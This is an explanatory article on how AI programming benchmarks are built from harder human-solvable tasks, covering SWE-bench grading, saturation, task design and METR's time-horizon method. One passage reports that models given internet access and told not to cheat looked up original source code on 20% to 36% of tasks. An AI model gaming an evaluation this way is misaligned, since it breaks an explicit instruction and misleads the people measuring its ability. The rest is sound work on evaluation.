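# Building AI capability benchmarks from progressively harder human-solvable tasks, and where the method breaks down

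## How the method works and what it assumes

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to measure what an AI system can do. The tasks may be exam questions, logic puzzles or bugs in real software. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only once a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents that AI developers had released since 2022.

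Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, people can no longer use its scores to tell which model is better. The standard remedy has long been to collect harder tasks that skilled people can still solve. Progressive difficulty scaling means replacing or extending a benchmark in this way whenever models master the old tasks. The method is easiest to follow in programming, because a computer can check a program by running it.

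A benchmark of this kind has four parts. The task is a single problem with defined inputs and a definition of success. The reference solution is a human-made answer that shows the task can be done. The grader, which can be a set of hidden tests, an answer key, a person or another model, decides whether an answer meets the definition of success. The score summarizes the grader's decisions, usually as the percentage of tasks solved. Models give different answers on different runs, so evaluators often let a model try each task several times. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a "trial."

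### One task, from bug report to verdict

*SWE-bench* shows how the parts of the method fit together. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss much of the world's open-source code. Users of a project report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue". To resolve it, a programmer submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve it.

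Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. The edits to the program became the reference solution, also called the "gold patch", and the edits to the tests became the grader. The researchers then ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch, and kept a candidate only if at least one test switched from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests called functions that the human programmer had newly named, since nobody could guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks, each with evidence that a human had solved the problem. That evidence took little extra work to produce, because the human had solved the problem for other reasons.

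One of these tasks, sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The person who filed the issue reported that an extension called napoleon wrongly formats a section headed "Other Parameters" when a certain setting is on, pointed to the suspect code, and gave examples that reproduce the error. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, an open model that they had trained further for this kind of work. Its input was 1,558 lines long and contained instructions, the issue, and the full text of the files that the gold patch had edited, but not the tests. Supplying the right files made the task easier than in the main experiment, where a search program chose the files and often chose the wrong ones.

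SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on. The gold patch makes the function check the setting before choosing the format.

To grade a patch, a script restores the project to its state before the human fix, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs all the tests. The tests fall into two groups. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the human fix and pass after it, so they check that the issue is gone. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the human fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. A solution counts only if every test in both groups passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. For sphinx-8713, one hidden test builds documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the expected text. SWE-Llama's patch produced the wrong text, so the task counted as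 unsolved, and the model got no credit for finding the right function.

The best model in the first round of experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

The verdict on sphinx-8713 was fair, but a grader can reject a correct solution (a false failure) or accept one that is wrong, incomplete or looked up (a false pass). Later audits of SWE-bench and its successors found that tests a programmer wrote to confirm one particular fix are prone to both errors.

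### The design loop

An early, clear statement of the rule comes from language research. GLUE, a collection of nine English-understanding tasks, was little more than a year old in July 2019 when the best system scored 88.4 on it. Non-expert humans had scored 87.1. A measured human result on the same tasks, such as a success rate or a time taken, is called a human baseline. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, set out to replace GLUE with tasks beyond the reach of current systems but "solvable by most college-educated English speakers". They received about 30 proposals through a public call, discarded the unsuitable ones, and tried the rest on people and a strong language model of the day. They then removed tasks that people could not do without long training or that the model did too easily, which left eight.

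The designer finds tasks that humans solve and models fail, confirms that they are solvable, publishes them, and starts again once scores rise. This method was still in use in November 2026, though the people involved had become more expensive to hire. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) recruited engineers to write change requests for codebases they knew well. A reviewer rejected any draft whose author had not solved the problem. The author then had to show that their own solution scored 100% and the unchanged code scored 0%, and to run a leading model, Claude Opus 5, on the task five times. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, and 17 of them wrote the final 100 tasks, which the team selected for difficulty against current models. The median reference solution changes 471 lines of code, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench.

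The best model scored 67.3% on this set. Launch scores like this are weak evidence about general programming ability, since the designers chose the tasks partly because models did badly on them. They are better evidence about differences between models, which were large, as the scores of seven models spanned 35 points.

Scores can rise quickly after a benchmark is published. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened for vague descriptions and unfair tests. According to Anthropic, the best scores on these tasks rose from 40% to over 80% within one year. Part of any such rise may come from contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Vrdoljak and colleagues keep 76 of their 100 tasks private for that reason.

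### The classic recipe

Most benchmarks that came out of this loop look alike. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in May 2026, lists four features they share. The tasks are text only, the output is easy to grade, the work takes an expert several hours at most, and experts do it better than models. Epoch AI's standard example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed difficult for models for a remarkably long time but is now saturated. Epoch AI concludes that this combination of features is obsolete and that designers should give up at least one of them.

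Each part of the method had a practical benefit. Text suited models that could only read and write text, and it allowed one simple format to work for every system. Wang and colleagues preferred simple formats so that researchers would not build a special model for each task. SWE-bench is not entirely text, since 32% of its tasks from the plotting library matplotlib include images in the issue.

Easy grading made it practical to repeat runs many times. Vrdoljak and colleagues report 3,495 scored runs, which is more patches than a team of engineers would want to read. In its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

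Short tasks kept the human work manageable. When OpenAI screened SWE-bench, three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, for about 5,100 reviews in all. They judged each task and estimated how long it would take to solve, but did not have to solve it. If each task had been a month's work, even judging it would have taken substantial effort.

The method relied most on experts being better than the models. This guaranteed that scores had room to rise and that someone who knew more than the model was always available to write the tasks and settle disputes about the answers.

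### What a human solver provides

A human solution shows that a task is possible. Without one, a score of zero could mean either that the model is too weak or that the task is broken. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the usual cause is a broken task, and Vrdoljak and colleagues told their task authors to investigate any result of 0%. A reference solution removes much of this doubt but not all of it, because whoever wrote it may have known things that the task description leaves out.

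The human solution also provides the answer key. In SWE-bench, a model's patch must pass the tests that passed after the human fix.

The method also needs a unit of difficulty, such as hours of human work. Hours are easy to understand and make it possible to compare tasks that otherwise have little in common. For example, OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour each for 77.8% of the original SWE-bench tasks. A model's time horizon uses the same unit, measuring how long humans take to complete tasks that the model solves with a stated probability, usually 50%.

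Finally, human solutions give the score a meaning. In August 2024, the model GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, or a third of a set of real problems that programmers had fixed. A score of 100% is not the human level, however, because many different people wrote the gold patches, each working on a project they had some reason to know, and no single person attempted every task. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than all of the tasks. Measuring how people perform on the whole set requires a human baseline, since a reference solution shows only that someone solved that task once.

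### Five assumptions

The loop keeps working as long as five things are true.

1. People can write harder tasks. Somebody has to think of a problem that current models fail, and describe it well enough that a failure reflects the model's ability and not a muddle in the question.
2. Some human can solve each task. It need not be the same human every time, but without one there is no reference solution.
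3. Someone or something can check the answer. The grader has to accept good solutions that look nothing like the reference, and reject bad ones that look very like it.
4. What is harder for humans is harder for models. Designers choose tasks by human measures, such as hours of work or years of training, and expect model scores to fall as those measures go up.
5. A new set lasts long enough to repay its cost. Experts are expensive, and a benchmark on which the top models tie after a few months has bought very few comparisons.

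The assumption that tasks harder for humans are also harder for models is the easiest of these to test, but the evidence for it is weak. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people and models on deliberately obscured code. For models trained to reason step by step, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. For models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions, it was close to zero. The models were small, such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, so the result may not carry over to the strongest ones. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.36 between open models' success on problems from the practice site LeetCode and the site's acceptance rate for human solutions. Acceptance rates are a crude measure of difficulty because they also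 depend on who chooses to attempt a problem.

Models also differ from each other in which tasks they solve. Claude 2 and SWE-Llama solved similar numbers of SWE-bench tasks when given the right files, 110 and 91, yet Claude 2 solved only 42% of the ones that SWE-Llama solved. The two leading models on ExpertCrowd-SWE had nearly equal overall scores but differed by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 tasks. No single human ordering of difficulty can fit models whose results differ this much. Human difficulty seems to be a usable guide to model performance across many tasks, but an unreliable one for any single task.

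The worry about the cost of building benchmarks comes mainly from mathematics. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how benchmarks moved in five years from grade-school arithmetic to research problems that take experts days. They argue that each generation needed more specialised authors and more checking, and saturated faster. Models took about three years to pass 90% on the grade-school set GSM8K, while Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of the AIME, a school competition, as soon as they were available. The trend is less consistent than these two results suggest. Benchmark designers don't pay for AIME problems, because they are written for the competition, and FrontierMath, which took a lot of expert time to build, still had a best score of about 41% on its main tiers a year after release. Marro and colleagues also list four conditions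 under which the whole approach fails, all of which involve humans no longer being able to write, answer, check or rank the questions.

### Saturation and the human ceiling

Two different limits can bring the loop to a stop, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. Akhtar and colleagues use the term only when the top scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores are indistinguishable but low, they call this stagnation, since a better kind of model may yet separate the scores again. Their definition does not depend on human performance, so a benchmark on which several models outperform people is not saturated if those models' scores still differ measurably.

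The human ceiling is the level beyond which no available human can write, solve or check the tasks. An expert who would be too expensive to hire for a month doesn't count as available. The limits on writing, solving and checking can lie at different levels. For example, Epoch AI has collected open mathematical problems that people have stated but failed to solve, where a program can check any proposed solution. Humans have reached their limit in solving these problems, but not in writing or checking them.

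Most benchmarks have saturated far below the limit of what humans can do. According to Anthropic, SWE-bench Verified was nearing saturation when the best scores passed 80%. Reviewers had estimated that fewer than 10% of its tasks would take an engineer more than an hour. Engineers routinely spend weeks on a single piece of work, so there were still plenty of harder problems that they knew how to solve.

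## Choosing harder programming tasks

Between 2021 and 2026, programming benchmarks went from functions of a few lines to projects that would take an engineer weeks. At each step, designers chose what to make harder, but their options were limited because they needed human solutions. Solved bug reports are easy to collect from the internet, while solved month-long projects are rare and expensive.

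### From single functions to large codebases

HumanEval, the best-known early set, consists of 164 short Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to test Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code from GitHub. The problems were written by hand because Codex had probably been trained on solutions to existing ones. More than ten public repositories, for example, held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. Each HumanEval problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should return, and an average of 7.7 tests check the result. One problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, which Codex got right in about 17% of its attempts. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the set, and a version with further training solved 37.7%.

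*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a harder set two months earlier, with 10,000 problems from Codeforces and similar sites. Most of the difficulty lies in finding an algorithm, and the problem statements average 293 words. The easiest problems are tasks like counting the vowels in a string, while the hardest are at the level of the top school and university competitions. People had written 232,421 correct solutions to the 10,000 problems. The best model solved 1.12% of the test problems and none at competition level.

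*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) used another collection of contest problems, CodeContests. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) also uses contest problems, but it keeps adding new ones and marks each with its release date, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems released after the model's training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* also reported signs that some models had overfitted to HumanEval, so their HumanEval scores overstated their general ability.

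SWE-bench made programming tasks harder largely by setting them in large existing codebases. Its average project has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the reference fix, called the gold patch, changes 33 lines in one or two files. Jimenez and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty came from finding the right place to edit. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program picked the files, 4.8% when it was given the files that the gold patch edits, and 5.9% when the researchers also cut those files down to the lines around the fix, so it still failed on 94% of the tasks when shown where to work.

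SWE-bench Verified screened the existing tasks without making any of them harder. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2% at launch but only 23% in a different scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It also shows that the tasks are small. Reviewers rated 39% of them as fixes of under 15 minutes, and these change five lines on average. Only three tasks were estimated to take more than four hours. Brand and Denain attribute this to how the tasks were selected. Merged changes that come with tests tend to be small, isolated bug fixes, and the screening then removed issues that an engineer could have solved only with more context. The time estimates may be too low, though. When the evaluation organisation METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84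 minutes.

### Bigger changes, more tools and whole programs

The next step was to require larger changes. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) excluded every task whose solution changed ten lines or fewer. The remaining solutions average 107 lines across four files. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are kept hidden for later checks, and 276 come from private code that the company Scale AI bought from startups. Human writers added a list of requirements to each task, including any function names used in the tests.

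Scale AI's launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), reported a best score of 23.3%, by GPT-5, when most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. A revised version of the paper lists GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 41.8% on the same public tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6%. A different setup can therefore nearly double a model's score, so a launch score means little without a description of how the models were run.

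Terminal-Bench made tool use part of the problem by giving an agent (a model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next) a command line and a goal. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a proposed task in which the agent must install Windows XP on a simulated computer. The instructions are short, but the agent has to build an installation disc that answers every setup question in advance, because a single pop-up window would stop the process. The installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the task never made it into the official set because it took too long to run.

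Four task sets from 2026 raise the difficulty in different ways. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, contains 113 new tasks in 91 repositories. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE's requests are shorter than those in SWE-Bench Pro, and its solutions are about 5.5 times as long. One task is to extend the small programming language ABS so that a user can pick, for example, every third item from a list.

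In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a finished program and its manual, but none of its source code, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs include the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite, and the median original has 8,635 lines. No model fully reproduced any of the programs. The best model passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of them.

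*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, including writing a C compiler and translating Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, into another programming language. Experts estimated that each task would take a person 40 to 400 hours. The tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, the commissioned set described earlier, require less work but involve code the model is unlikely to know well. Vrdoljak and colleagues encouraged their engineers to combine two kinds of work in one task, such as making a program faster while keeping its error handling intact, because tasks with only one kind were usually too easy.

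SWE-Marathon has human-written solutions to the tasks as posed, while ProgramBench relies on the work of each project's original developers. The median ProgramBench project is almost eight years old and has 22 contributors. The developers had no time limit, while a model gets six hours and no internet access. The developers' work proves that the program can exist, but not that any person could rebuild it from its behaviour in six hours.

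### How long each set lasted

| Benchmark | Launch | Tasks | What became harder | Who had solved the tasks | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | May 2021 | 10,000 | Algorithms | Programmers on contest sites | 1.1% | – |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 164 | New, hand-written functions | The researchers | 28.8% (37.7% with further training) | 95% or more (mid-2026) |
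| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | Large codebases | Project contributors | 1.96% | Evaluators moved to Verified |
| LiveCodeBench | March 2024 | Keeps growing | Unseen problems | Contest participants | Depends on the months tested | Depends on the months tested |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | Nothing; clearer tasks | Project contributors | 33.2% | 95.0% (June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench | 2025 | 89 in the 2026 paper | Use of tools | Task authors | Differs by version | Differs by version |
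| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | 1,865 (731 public) | Larger changes, private code | Professional developers | 23.3% | 80.0% (mid-2026) |
| ProgramBench | May 2026 | 200 | Whole programs | Original development teams | 0% | – |
| SWE-Marathon | June 2026 | 20 | Duration | Task authors | Under 30% | – |
| DeepSWE | 2026 | 113 | Short requests, long solutions | Task authors | About 70% | 72.3% (October 2026) |
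| ExpertCrowd-SWE | November 2026 | 100 | Unfamiliar code, combined demands | Task authors | 67.3% with partial credit | – |

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the later scores for HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored the 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. The highest score in Scale AI's own runs, which had not yet included that model, was about 60%. The ExpertCrowd-SWE figure is not directly comparable with the others because it includes partial credit. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced a fully correct solution in only 26.6% of its runs. The launch scores for ProgramBench and SWE-Marathon probably understate what the best models can do now, because newer releases have replaced the models tested.

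Top scores on HumanEval took three to four years to reach the 95% range. On SWE-bench Verified, they rose from 33% to 95% in 22 months. OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results four months before scores reached 95%, after an audit found faulty tests and memorised solutions. Top scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in about nine months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026 because of broken tasks. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 initially led the next model by 12 points, but by 4 October 2026 four newer models were within 0.9 points of each other.

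The lifetimes do seem to be getting shorter, but four sets are weak evidence of a trend, and they did not all end in the same way. Models solved nearly all of HumanEval, whereas on DeepSWE their scores converged at around 72%. DeepSWE also had much less room for improvement, since its first leader already scored 70%. The comparison between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro is more informative. SWE-Bench Pro required much larger patches and started from a lower score, yet it lasted about half as long.

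### Where the tasks come from

Writing tasks by hand gives the designers full control, and no model can have seen the answers before publication. But the work is slow, which helps explain why HumanEval has only 164 problems. Once the problems are on the internet, later models may also have seen the answers.

Contest sites offer thousands of problems with correct human solutions, difficulty ratings and dates. But contestants write programs from scratch, while most engineers work on existing code. Collections of these problems can also have too few tests. Some problems in APPS have only two tests each. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 of these problems where one model's solution had passed the tests, and found that 8 of the solutions were wrong.

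Mining repositories produces many real tasks that already have solutions and tests. But the tasks are biased towards the small, tidy fixes that Brand and Denain describe, and towards famous projects. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from one web framework, Django. The answers are also usually online. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of them, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code.

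Deng and colleagues tried to keep mined solutions out of training data by choosing public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expect AI companies to avoid such code, but this is a guess, and the code bought from startups is better protected. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on the startup tasks and about 23% on the public ones. Memorisation could explain part of the gap, but the startup tasks may simply be harder.

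A benchmark designer who commissions tasks from engineers can specify the kind of difficulty and keep the solutions secret. ExpertCrowd-SWE bars the engineers from using any bug that already has a public fix. They may use AI to set up the environment, but not to come up with the task or write the reference solution. Even paid experts submit some flawed tasks. The recorded reasons for rejecting submissions include four untested reference solutions, three poor graders and one impossible task.

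Commissioned sets also tend to be small, which makes their scores less precise. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, the choice of tasks creates an uncertainty of 3.3 to 5.5 points in either direction, depending on the model, while running the same tasks again moves a score by less than two points. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so its scores depend even more on the choice of tasks.

Commissioned tasks now look like the strongest option for comparing the very best models, since OpenAI has stopped recommending both of the main mined sets. However, part of the evidence comes from ExpertCrowd, which has an interest in the result because it belongs to Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers. Mining still makes sense for a team that needs hundreds of tasks on a small budget, provided it writes new tests. ProgramBench falls between the two approaches. It takes existing programs but changes the question,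 and an AI agent writes the tests by running the original program and recording what it does.

### Fair and unfair difficulty

A designer under pressure to produce low scores can always get them by leaving something out. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore told their authors that difficulty must come from reasoning and never from withheld information. They accept four sources of difficulty:

- The solver has to understand how several parts of the code work together.
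- The task contains a real trade-off, where going faster, for example, costs something that the request says to keep.
- The repository follows conventions that nobody has written down but that a careful reader can discover.
- The work comes in a chain, so that an early decision shapes the later steps.

They also rule out tasks that are unfairly hard because the tests depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the repository, or because the tests accept only one implementation and the request does not hint at which. They rule out tasks that are too easy because a single file gives the whole answer away, or because the agent can read the grader or the reference solution.

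Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, reaches similar conclusions in a guideline that presents them as personal opinions rather than the project's official rules. One common fault, which the guideline calls "clerical difficulty", is a task that an agent can fail by, for example, putting a dollar sign in a field that should contain only a number. Such a failure is real but reveals little about engineering ability. To check whether a task depends on hidden knowledge, Bercovich reads the reference solution. A fair solution investigates the system before fixing what it finds, while one that goes straight to the fix may rely on something only the task's author knew.

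Designers disagree about how much to tell the solver. The tests in a mined task often require details that are missing from the original bug report. SWE-Bench Pro adds these details to the task description. Bercovich prefers short instructions, because every extra sentence can introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests don't check. ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps its requests short, with a median of 148 words, and instead changes the tests so that they check behaviour from the outside and accept any sensible design. This seems better where possible, because a detailed list of requirements spares the solver some of the thinking an engineer would have to do. ProgramBench lets the solver run the original program as often as it likes, so it can discover any behaviour that the tests check.

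Task size is also disputed. Bercovich argues that making a task bigger does not make it better, and that the difficulty should come from the problem, not the amount of work. Desai and colleagues, including Bercovich, reply in effect that large projects are hard in their own way, because a change in one component affects others. Their results give some support to both views. In a sample of 526 failed attempts, 42% ended with code that did not work, but another 31% ran out of time. The agents did not know their time limit, and unannounced resource limits are unfair under the guideline. However, announcing the limit may not help. When the Terminal-Bench team told agents how many minutes were left, the agents began to act irrationally towards the end.

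### One task in two versions

For example, a task could use an invented repository that handles bookings for a chain of swimming pools. A fair request would say that customers can cancel for a refund up to 24 hours before their booking starts, and that nobody may receive a refund twice.

This task description is short and complete, but the work is hard because it involves both the booking code and the payment code. The payment provider sometimes transfers the money but fails to confirm it in time, so a program that simply tries again would pay twice. The existing code avoids this by attaching a unique label to every payment, which lets the provider ignore repeats. This convention is undocumented, but every payment in the repository follows it. The solver also has to decide early whether to free the customer's place before or after the refund, because the order determines what the program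 must undo if something fails halfway. The hidden tests use the same web interface as customers do. One test makes the provider pay without confirming, then checks that the money has arrived exactly once.

ExpertCrowd-SWE's scoring rule would suit this task. Suppose freeing the place is worth 0.3, refunding the right amount 0.3 and avoiding a double refund 0.4. The task author marks the last requirement as a "blocker", which caps the score at 0.5 if the solution fails it. A solution that meets the other two requirements but refunds twice would then score 0.5 instead of 0.6. The author can also add a "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, and a solution that fails it scores 0 overall. Partial credit keeps hard tasks informative. Four of the seven models in ExpertCrowd-SWE produced fully correct solutions in only 1% to 4% of their runs, but their partial scores ranged from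 32% to 40%, with one model clearly ahead.

The full text of the unfair request is "add cancellation with refunds". Its tests require the program to keep a 10% fee when a customer cancels less than 48 hours in advance, a rule that the author heard from the finance manager and that isn't in the repository. The tests also call a function named `cancel_and_refund`, but that name isn't in the request. An excellent engineer who handles the double refund correctly would still fail.

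Models might score 10% on either version, so the task's author can't detect the problem from the score alone. The author can find it by tracing each thing the tests check to the sentence in the request, or the place in the code, where a solver could have learned it. The fee and the function name appear in neither. The tests can reach the program through the web interface, which makes the function name irrelevant, and the request can state the fee. Applying the fee takes only a line or two of code, so omitting it made the task much harder to pass without making it harder to program.

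## Putting tasks in order of difficulty

A percentage score counts a ten-minute fix the same as a week of work. To show how hard the solved tasks were, or that a new set is harder than the old one, designers need to label each task's difficulty. They can ask experts to estimate it, time people doing the tasks, use contest results, or look at which models solved which tasks.

### Where difficulty labels come from

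The easiest method is to guess how long each task would take a person. The 93 annotators who screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI estimated that 196 of its 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes, 259 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 over an hour. Long tasks were scarce even though OpenAI included as many of them as it could. The estimates assume an engineer who can find the solution and who, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, has already had a few hours to learn the code.

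Researchers at METR have also guessed the lengths of tasks that people later completed in timed attempts. Alexander Barry compared the guesses with the measured times in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a 2026 note for METR, and found that about 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of the true length, which for a one-hour task means between 15 minutes and four hours.

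Timing people costs far more. Kwa and colleagues labeled most of their 170 tasks using over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would be about $250,000. Most of the work went into tasks of a minute or more, which METR gave to professionals with about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same environment as the models and had their screens recorded to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. Only 286 of their 558 attempts succeeded, so METR needed about two attempts for every usable time. Very long tasks are often too expensive to time. In its revised set, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

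A measured time also depends on who does the work. On issues from METR's own codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR labels tasks with the time they would take someone who has the right skills but doesn't know the project. Three models' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', although there were only five issues.

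Contest problem ratings are free for benchmark designers because contestants produce them by competing. On Codeforces, a problem's rating is roughly the rating of a contestant who would have an even chance of solving it during the contest. Many contestants with known ratings attempt each problem, so the problem ratings are probably more precise than an average over four paid engineers. But they only exist for contest problems, and they measure how hard it is to find an algorithm under time pressure. They don't measure how hard it is to understand someone else's code, which is the main difficulty in some tasks.

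The last method, fitting an item response model, needs no humans. This statistical model estimates the ability of solvers and the difficulty of tasks together from who solved what. Psychologists developed such models for exams. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each solver has an ability a, each task has a difficulty d, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−(a − d))). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted chances fit the recorded results as closely as possible. This gives a high difficulty to tasks that only strong models solve and a high ability to the models that solve them.

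Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page applies this model to 67,000 results from 134 systems on all 500 tasks. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the results and used it to predict the other 20%. When a success and a failure were picked at random from that 20%, the model had given the success the higher probability 94% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of these pairs include an easy task and a hard one, but one number per task and one per system clearly capture a great deal about the results.

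Difficulty labels of this kind have no natural unit, and someone has to run many models to get them. If no model has solved a task, the data show only that it is harder than anything the models can do. This is a problem for new benchmarks because designers most want to rank those tasks. The Rasch model also treats difficulty as the same for every system. That is only roughly true, since the two leading models on ExpertCrowd-SWE tied overall but differed widely on individual tasks.

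Some researchers try to estimate difficulty without the runs. In *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a language model predicts a task's difficulty from the problem statement and, in one version, the tests, without seeing the solution. Others infer difficulty from contests between models.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR's time horizon combines measured human times with a curve borrowed from item response models. Kwa and colleagues calculated it as follows.

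1. They collected tasks of very different lengths. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. At least one person had completed each task.
2. They timed people and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For attempts of one hour and four hours, this gives two hours, while the ordinary average gives two and a half. Where nobody had succeeded under the timed conditions, they estimated.
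3. They ran each model about eight times on each task, with the same tools that the people had, and counted each run as a success or a failure. Where a task had a sliding score, the pass mark was a human level of performance.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. Tasks from large groups of similar tasks counted for less, so that 20 variants of one puzzle could not dominate the result.
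5. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.
6. They plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which was 212 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic function:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

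Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, p depends only on the number of doublings between t and h for a given b.

Suppose a model has h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6. On a 60-minute task, the two logarithms cancel and p is 1/2. A 30-minute task is one doubling shorter, so p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%. On a two-hour task, p is about 35%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. At that length, the exponential term equals 1/4, so b times the number of doublings is ln 4, or about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving 60 minutes 2.31 times gives about 12 minutes.

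The large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is realistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Slopes from different sources are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. METR's modelling note uses natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.87 there.

An ordinary item response model estimates each task's difficulty from the results. METR instead sets difficulty in advance, using how long the task takes humans, and estimates only the AI model's parameters. This gives the horizon a unit that anyone can understand, but the horizon means little if human time is a poor guide to which tasks are hard for AI models.

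### Does human time predict what models find hard?

Across METR's own tasks, human completion time predicts difficulty for models. In the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. *BRIDGE* (2026) first estimated difficulty from model results, then compared it with human time, and found a similar figure of 81% on METR's tasks. It then used the fitted line to estimate human times for benchmarks that lack exact ones, including SWE-bench Verified and the security benchmark Cybench.

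The relationship is weaker elsewhere. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only about 0.42 between fitted difficulty and human time on 1,676 tasks, in line with the modest correlations for obscured code and LeetCode problems.

A likely reason for the disagreement is the range of the tasks. METR's longest tasks take about 100,000 times as long as its shortest. Almost any measure of difficulty would rank writing fast code for a graphics chip above choosing a file name. Most benchmarks cover a far narrower range, where differences in human time are smaller and other properties of a task matter more.

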